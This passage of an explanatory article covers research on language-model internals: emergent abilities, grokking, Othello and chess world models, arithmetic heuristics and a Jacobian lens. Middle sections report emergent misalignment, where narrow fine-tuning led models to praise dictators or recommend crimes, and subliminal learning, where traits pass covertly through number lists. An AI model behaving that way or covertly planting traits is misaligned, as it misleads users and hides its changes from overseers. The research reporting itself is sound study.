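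On eight of the 12 sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This score is continuous, but it showed the same threshold.

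Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, one of the scores with which Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The score improved even before the threshold, but this need not mean that the models knew more. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options. If it always gives one random option a probability of 1, it scores 0 when it is right and 1² + 1² = 2 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average. If it gives each option 0.25, it scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. This is half the previous score, although the model knows no more and its probabilities only reflect its lack of knowledge better. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found with this score may therefore reflect better-calibrated guesses rather than a growing ability.

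Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition makes the threshold more precise but doesn't explain it. The training loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a particular skill could improve quickly while the average barely changes.

### When the random seed decides

Researchers usually train only one large model of each size, so they can't tell whether a jump in ability comes from the size or from chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers of each size, each with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

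At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew gradually. Suppose that share is 10%, 40%, 70% and 90% at four sizes. A laboratory that trains one network per size may well get two failures followed by two successes and report a sudden new ability.

The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues used the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them. They conclude that each network really does either learn the skill or fail to learn it, but that the size at which one network succeeds is little evidence of the minimum size required. Successful networks first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most networks succeeded.

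Full language models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained each model again from 80 seeds. Some but not all of the copies with half a billion weights learned to answer in multiple-choice format when exam questions made up 10% of the training mix. All of the copies with 1.5 billion weights learned it. This is weaker evidence about new abilities, because the copies mainly had to relearn a format and could still use most of what the original model had learned.

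In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internals at the point when it began to succeed. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size and copies saved throughout training. Models of the same size learned to continue a repeated sequence at quite different times in training, and some small ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

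In the run the researchers examined, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Over the same interval, the attention patterns of several heads changed from nearly uniform to the previous-token and copying patterns of an induction circuit. The researchers then applied the later copy's attention patterns to the most influential heads of the copy from just before the change. This gave the earlier copy most of the later copy's performance, so the lack of those patterns had been limiting the ability.

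For this simple task, a new process formed at about the time the ability appeared. But the saved copies of the model were 1,000 training steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. The researchers also defined success using a single prompt per task, although they report similar results with several.

### Grokking

Some networks learn their training examples perfectly, keep failing on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly succeed, which researchers call grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network when it learns modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 is 2. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 positions, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

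The network soon got all the training pairs right but nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. The network was trained directly to do modular addition, but the jump in accuracy was still a surprise.

The network solves the task with rotations, as we could on a clock. Nine o'clock is at 270° and five o'clock at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or two o'clock. For each number a, the network stores the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, where k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go around the circle. It then combines the two inputs with identities such as

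cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and gives every possible answer c a score that, apart from scaling, is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over a few values of k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With only one value of k, some wrong answer would always get 0.998, almost as much. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

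Nanda and colleagues confirmed this with ablations. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. This is unusually strong evidence of a genuine process, because the researchers can write down the whole procedure, it works on new pairs, and the output depends on it.

They then tracked the rotation circuit during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them. They found that the circuit grew steadily while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped later, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the parts that had memorised the training pairs. The loss on new pairs, a continuous score, also stayed high for a long time, so even smooth scores can fail to show a process that is already forming. A sudden jump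 also doesn't show that a new process formed at that moment, because in this network the circuit was already there.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also analyses the task in terms of a memorising circuit and a generalising one, much like those in the networks that Gibson and colleagues trained on Markov chains. The delay isn't essential. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), networks whose architecture left less room for memorising learned modular addition faster. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), different training settings can produce different circuits for the task, known as "Clock" and "Pizza". Two networks could therefore compute the same correct sums in different ways.

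### Other explanations of emergent abilities

Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that emergent abilities come from "a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge" and are not new abilities (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Many of the cases that Wei and colleagues collected involve prompts with examples, so a large model may do better just because it makes better use of the examples.

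Even if in-context learning explains many untrained abilities, it would still need an explanation, because the training objective doesn't specify it either. Experiments with task vectors and attention heads have found internal processes behind some of it. An ability is therefore no less genuine for being explained by in-context learning, and researchers can use the explanation to choose which circuits to examine.

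Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergent." In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system becomes describable in a new and much simpler way. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and volume without tracking any molecules. Suddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program missing one loop may fail completely until someone adds it, but nobody would call the improvement emergent.

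Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems whose order arises from simple parts, such as molecules, from systems that absorb structure from a complex environment, as language models do. The more of the world's regularities a model's training text already contains, the less surprising its abilities are. They therefore want evidence that a network has formed a compact internal description and uses it to do the task, and they found this evidence incomplete for language models. The modular-addition circuit is a good candidate by their standard, because it uses five frequencies instead of a table of 12,769 sums.

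Capable language models have been compared to calculators, whose many separate functions exceed human arithmetic without amounting to intelligence. In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. These results show that strong abilities exist but not what produces them, because a correct proof, like a correct sum, is an example of behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

An ability or trait that developers didn't intend can still have plenty of support in the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the requests hadn't asked for. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, using "emergent" to mean that the behaviour spreads beyond the narrow training task,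 not that it is absent in smaller models.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the misalignment did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change, which seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever supplies it.

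*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same spread in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The effect also occurred in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of that training can't fully explain it. It occurred under reinforcement learning too, where the model received only a score for each answer. Since a score carries little information, the researchers suspect that training activates something already present in the model.

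To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million directions whose activation had increased most, then steered the model along each. One direction, which they call the toxic persona, controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour.

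The direction also became more active in all the misaligned models without any steering, and suppressing it made them behave better, so it very probably mediates part of the effect. The suppression result is more informative than the finding that steering along the direction produces misalignment, because the researchers chose their final ten directions by how strongly steering along them did so. They could also undo the misalignment from insecure code by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples.

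Nadaf tested whether the relevant directions exist before the bad fine-tuning begins. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions that overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

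However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked the effects of the training altogether instead of just preventing their spread. The Qwen model also failed to reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code. It gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on educational code. The experiment with added directions doesn't have the first problem, and its results agree with those for GPT-4o.

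Training on a narrow topic can change a model broadly. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises one explanation, which is that different kinds of bad training data push models in the same direction because a general change is more stable, and fits the data better, than a change confined to one topic.

The direction probably comes from ordinary text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified such directions in four open models, where steering produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these directions and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the developers got a character they had not intended from data that contained many examples of it, though proving that those documents created the directions would require training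 a model without them.

### Subliminal learning

Fine-tuning data can also pass on a trait that no reader could find in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves, for example, wolves.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and software discards every reply that contains anything else.
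3. The researchers fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of these lists.
4. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% when training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt, and in 97.9% when both used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. With the default prompt, training had no effect for some animals, such as dolphins.

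The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. The researchers used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small matrix to add to them. The rank of this matrix limits how complex the change can be. With the default prompt, the preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32, weaker at lower and higher ranks, and absent when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. With no system prompt in the test, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

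Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, a training method. The student's answers really do change, so the effect is not an artefact of measurement, and something in the student's activations must be responsible.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single direction, which they found by subtracting the teacher's average activations under a neutral prompt from those under the animal prompt. When they removed this direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Training shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference, and adding it to the original model produced the preference without any training.

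They propose that a direction for "loves wolves" also happens to affect which numbers the model writes. A student with the same original weights can reproduce those numbers by shifting its activations in the same direction, which gives it the preference too. This would explain why the trait rarely passes between different models, whose directions have different side effects. It also fits the finding that preferences for animals for which steering didn't work, such as giraffes and frogs, didn't transfer through number lists either.

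The trait is therefore in the statistics of the data, not in their meaning. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more probable each number token became when the teacher had the trait. In lists from a teacher that preferred owls, five tokens per list accounted for an average of 67% of the total difference.

In a preliminary experiment, Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, removed even this source by using no teacher and drawing the numbers at random. They estimated how much training on each number would push the model towards naming a chosen animal, such as the elephant, and then excluded selected numbers from the training penalty. The model's favourite animal changed accordingly. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between copies with different random seeds. The researchers produced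 the preference deliberately, although the numbers had nothing to do with elephants.

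## World models or collections of heuristics

A list of chess moves such as "e4 e5 Nf3" doesn't show where the pieces are, but a player must know this to continue the list legally. A model trained only to continue such lists could develop a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produced the data. It could instead rely on many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. Board games suit this question because researchers can calculate the true position after every move and compare it with the model's activations.

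### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change squares other than the one recorded for it in the move list.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded games beginning with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02% on games it could not have seen.

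They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. On an untrained network, both kinds were wrong on at least a quarter of squares. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a probe with a hidden layer might itself have computed the board state.

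Li and colleagues got better evidence by adjusting the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves among the predictions and legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Memorised continuations can't explain that result, since no game in the training data led to such a board.

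### Mine and theirs

The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, rather than as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the second distinction. These were right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on colour.

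Suppose one number in the activations, m, is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and another, t, is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black if m and t have the same sign, so its colour depends on the product m × t. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two numbers, and no weighted sum separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe with a hidden layer can separate them, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one.

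The right directions also made the board simpler to edit. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "theirs" direction for a square to the activations and got 0.10 errors per position. The board can thus be decoded from Othello-GPT's activations, and the model uses it to predict moves.

Much of an Othello board can be guessed without working out which discs change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probes with a baseline that records which player played on each square and when, but never flips a disc. It concludes that the case for a world model is strongest with the mine/theirs encoding. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all seven learned the board layout and represented it similarly.

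Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut could work there. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, with 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the board.

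### Chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in 16 million human chess games written as text. The larger model, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% in an untrained network.

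To test whether the model uses its board representation to choose moves, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from its activations, leaving the text unchanged. The intervention raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92%. The edit was imprecise, as it also made the probes' readings of nearby pawns less distinct.

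The model's activations also indicated whether the players were strong or weak, which isn't shown on the board but helps to predict human moves. When a game began with 20 random moves, the model won 16.7% of its games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. Adding a direction for high skill to its activations raised this to 43.2%, so the model could play better from such positions than it normally did.

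Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained 24 chess models and had software play legal moves chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. The software forced every model into illegal moves, and it succeeded in at least 97% of games against the 12 models trained on random games.

They also tried an opponent that sought positions where a probe misread the board. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, such positions should lead to many illegal moves. In all 12 models trained on random games, they led to fewer illegal moves than random play did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their models. However, their probes read the last layer, while Karvonen's worked best at layer 12 of 16. By the last layer, a model has already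 chosen its move, and a board that it used earlier may be represented less clearly. The two studies therefore don't directly contradict each other. Together, they show that a model can use a board in typical positions without following the rules of chess in every position.

### Local rules in Othello

Finding a representation of the board in a model doesn't show how the model computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule, roughly, marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, because the move on A4 may have trapped the discs beside it. It is wrong when B4 or C4 is still "mine", and later layers then have to correct the error.

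Other rules detect legal moves using neurons, which are individual numbers inside a feed-forward part. A neuron becomes large for certain inputs and then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. In Othello, 1,036 arrangements of discs make a particular move legal, and neurons in three of the layers detected 75.2% of these almost perfectly. Some other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

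*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for neurons that follow simple rules. Short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. The researchers then removed the neurons linked to one arrangement of pieces that makes a particular square a legal move. Outside the centre of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different arrangement made the same square legal. The neurons therefore have the specific effect that the rules describe, but in most cases something else kept the move's probability above that threshold.

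The definition of a world model includes both state and rules. The board edits show that Othello-GPT represents the state of the board and that this representation affects its moves. These findings suggest that it learned the rules largely as a list of special cases, separately for each square, although the rule for trapping discs is the same everywhere.

### Arithmetic without a procedure

Arithmetic is a clearer example of heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward parts of the middle and later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to achieve most of the model's performance.

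Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, a third raises the scores of numbers from 130 to 165, and each neuron adds 2 points. Then 158 gets 6 points and no other number gets more than 4. Together the neurons select the answer, although no single neuron has calculated it.

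The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they removed all the neurons for one type of pattern, accuracy on sums that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Removing neurons chosen to match a particular sum reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of other neurons. When the model made mistakes, the relevant neurons were present but together gave the correct answer too little support.

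The small network that learned modular addition used one compact procedure, combining rotations, for every pair of numbers. Llama's collection of heuristics is less tidy and less reliable, but it is more general than a table of memorised sums. A rule about last digits, for example, works for thousands of sums and is also a step in the method children learn at school. Nikankin and colleagues caution that these models process numbers up to a certain size as single tokens, so models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

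### A street map from taxi rides

Legal moves and correct sums are weak evidence of a world model, because a model can produce them without representing the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

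Two proposed tests look further ahead. The compression test takes two different sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows some continuation after one that it rules out after the other. Both tests use only the model's output probabilities.

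The researchers applied them to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east". The routes were either random walks or real taxi journeys reconstructed as shortest paths, with or without simulated traffic. The detour test replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by a probe | Same place, same continuations | Valid route without detours | Valid route with 10% detours |
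|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random slips in following an accurate map.

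The detour test is harsh for models trained on shortest paths, because their training data contained no inefficient turns to recover from. It is fairer to the model trained on random walks, which handled occasional detours well and still completed 74% of routes when detours made up three quarters of the turns. Yet in half of all cases, the continuations it allowed from the same place depended on how it had got there. A probe could decode its location from the activations almost perfectly, but Vafa and colleagues didn't change the activations, so their results can't show how much the model used the location.

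Sequence models don't always fail these tests. Othello-GPT did well on both when trained on random games, but poorly when trained on a much smaller set of championship games. Random games and random walks cover many more situations than expert play does, which probably makes it harder for a model to succeed with rules that work only in common situations.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model can reuse what it has learned. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further on small sets of examples of a different quantity that also depends on the solar system's state, and checked its predictions for new cases. If the model represents positions, speeds and masses, these predictions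 should depend on them. The researchers call this test an inductive bias probe, although it examines behaviour, unlike the probes that read activations.

One such quantity was the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. When software searched for the formula that best fitted them, it found a different one for each of five groups of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search found Newton's law when the predictions came from a system that had been given the true state.

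That comparison favours the system given the true state. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a model given only positions has little evidence of m₁. This could explain errors in the size of the force, but not a formula that ignores distance.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the input. Vafa and colleagues had represented each coordinate with one of 7,000 tokens. These tokens began training with unrelated random vectors, so the model had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the models learned to tolerate small errors.

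What these models represented depended on how many earlier positions they could read. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force more accurately (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues compare this to the difference between Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and Newton, who explained them by a force.

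A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. For small time steps Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the model only has to work out the last. For a planet of fixed mass, acceleration is proportional to force, so any model that predicts well from two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force. A probe can use the same formula to calculate the force if it can read the three positions precisely. The result therefore shows that the model's activations contain information about the force, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses force as a separate step. Liu and colleagues didn't test this by changing the activations.

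### Partial models and large sets of rules

An ellipse is still a model of an orbit. It summarises the whole path in a few numbers, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment it gave better long-range predictions than the force did. If researchers fail to find Newton's law in a network, the network may therefore still have a model of its data, but it lacks the particular model that would also apply to tasks such as calculating forces.

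Othello models can also represent the board only partially. When Vafa and colleagues retrained such models to output the board, the boards often contained errors but allowed the same next moves as the true ones. The models had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they were originally trained on. Even the best linear probes of Othello-GPT don't rule this out. If 99.6% of squares are right and errors are independent, all 64 are right in only about 77% of positions (0.996⁶⁴).

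Finding many local rules in a network also doesn't prove that it has no algorithm. In the discussion of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, one reader points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If it ran them all at once, they could look like unrelated rules. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay a 60-move game one move at a time. Another reader adds that a transformer can't take the board it has computed for one move and feed it back into its early layers to work out the next, so rules that are only probably right may be close to the best it can do.

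A large enough set of rules can thus match a general procedure on familiar inputs, but the two can still differ inside the network. In Othello-GPT, the rules contribute to a shared representation of the board, so changing one square changes all the moves that depend on it. In Llama's arithmetic, many of the rules directly favour particular answers, with no comparable state to edit. Other differences appear on unfamiliar inputs, such as frequent detours or a chess opponent that looks for mistakes. If a set of rules passed those tests and could be generated from a short description, there would be little reason to deny that the network had learned the procedure.

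Even then, a model that has learned one world isn't necessarily good at learning others. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) makes this point in discussing the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who sees the Othello results as support for the claim that language models build world models. The model's map of the board is evidence about the training process, but it doesn't show that the finished model can discover new rules by itself.

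### A map in the weights

Models can also form a map from isolated facts. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues at Google Research and Carnegie Mellon University trained transformers to memorise which points in a network are neighbours. The network had many separate paths of equal length leading out from one central point. Each fact named only two neighbouring points, and the model had to store it in its weights.

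The usual account is that a model stores such facts in a lookup table. Each point u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a matrix W connects the vectors of neighbours:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The study contrasts this associative memory with geometric memory, in which the vectors themselves reflect the layout:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Suppose one path starts at A1 and another at B1, and the model has to find which one leads to the endpoint A6. With a lookup table, it has to go back from A6 to A5, then to A4 and so on. With geometric memory, points on the same path have similar vectors, so the model can compare A6 with each starting point directly. If A6 is (0.9, 0.1), A1 is (1, 0.1) and B1 is (0.1, 1), the dot product with A6 is 0.91 for A1 and 0.19 for B1. A single comparison replaces the five steps, even though no fact mentions A1 and A6 together.

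The researchers trained models on all the neighbour facts and on the correct first step for 75% of the paths. The models then found the first step for the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy on networks of as many as 50,000 points, without being trained on the steps in between. The vectors of a path's first point and endpoint were more similar to each other than to those of other paths.

This similarity also appeared when the models had trained only on neighbours, so the path questions didn't create it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether the model forms a map because it can't store a table or because a map is easier to learn. With the points' vectors fixed at random values, the same small networks could still memorise the facts as a table. In wide networks, a table formed in two training steps and the map in about 100. In a simpler two-layer network, they found that training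 itself strengthens broad patterns in the layout, much as repeated averaging does in the grid of words. They don't explain why this happens in full transformers.

The map does seem to be useful here, though it is disputed whether the grid of words helps a model continue its text. Models with fixed random vectors failed to find the paths, but fixing the vectors also leaves fewer weights to train. A model retrieves facts less exactly from a map than from a table, and it may infer connections between things that are merely close together on the map.

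### Visual tasks and physics in video models

Video generators raise the same question on a larger scale, but the evidence is mostly behavioural. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) argues that Google's Veo 3 can perform a wide variety of visual tasks it wasn't trained for. "Zero-shot" means the model gets an instruction but no examples. The paper tests this by prompting the model and examining the eight-second videos it produces. It also compares Veo 3 with Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, to show how quickly performance is improving.

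A language model rewrites the user's prompt before Veo 3's video generator receives it. The paper acknowledges that for some tasks the solution probably comes from the language model, and it treats the two as a single system. Suppose a user provides a picture of a maze and asks for a video of the way out. If the language model works out the route and describes it in the new prompt, the generator only has to draw it. Researchers could test the two separately by asking the language model to solve the maze on its own, or by sending the generator a fixed prompt that doesn't contain the route.

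Even when the generator solves a task by itself, its success doesn't establish what internal process it used. Genie 3's consistent scenes don't either. The same is true of physics. A convincing video of a ball falling and bouncing shows that the model predicts such scenes well, but the orbit model also predicted well and still didn't yield Newton's law. A behavioural test would be more informative if it put familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as weaker gravity, and checked whether they all moved accordingly. Internal evidence would require the same kind of intervention as for Genie 3, but on an object's speed or its distance from the camera.

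## An unspoken working memory inside the model

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a language model could first identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The word *spider* appears neither in the sentence nor in the answer, 8, so the model would have to hold the idea of a spider in its activations between the two steps. It could also take a shortcut, such as a stored association between spinning webs and the number 8.

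*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models do hold such intermediate ideas, in a small part of activation space called the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), nobody designed the J-space; it formed during training. It is already present when a model has only learned to predict text, before further training turns the model into an assistant. Earlier Anthropic research had traced hidden multi-step reasoning and rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to *J-Space* (2026). The new claim is that many such ideas share one format, which many parts of the model can use.

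### The Jacobian lens

The researchers looked for activations that make the model more likely to write a particular word, now or later. Take the residual-stream vector h at layer ℓ and position t. If we change it by a small amount δ, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. At position t′, the effect is approximately

change in final vector ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

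The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j measures how much the i-th number of the final vector changes per unit change in the j-th number of h. Multiplying the result by the model's output matrix, W, gives the change in every token's score.

The effect in a single text may depend on what that text happens to be about. Suppose a change along one direction raises the score of *spider* by 2 in one text, by 1 in another and by 0 in a third. The average is 1, so this direction generally favours *spider*. Another direction might raise the score by 3 in one text and lower it by 3 in another, which averages to 0. The researchers therefore average the Jacobian:

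J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

They used 1,000 stretches of text, each 128 tokens long. To read an activation vector, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output. This gives a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to promote. It also gives each token its own direction at each layer, called its lens vector, which is the token's row in the matrix W·J_ℓ.

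An older method, the logit lens, multiplies h by W directly, as if no layers remained. This works in late layers but often fails in earlier ones, where a different direction may represent the same idea. For example, suppose the output vectors are (0, 1) for *spider* and (1, 0) for *ant*, and later layers swap the two numbers in h. If h is (3, 0), the logit lens gives *ant* a score of 3 and *spider* 0. The Jacobian lens first applies this swap, turning h into (0, 3), and so correctly gives *spider* 3 and *ant* 0.

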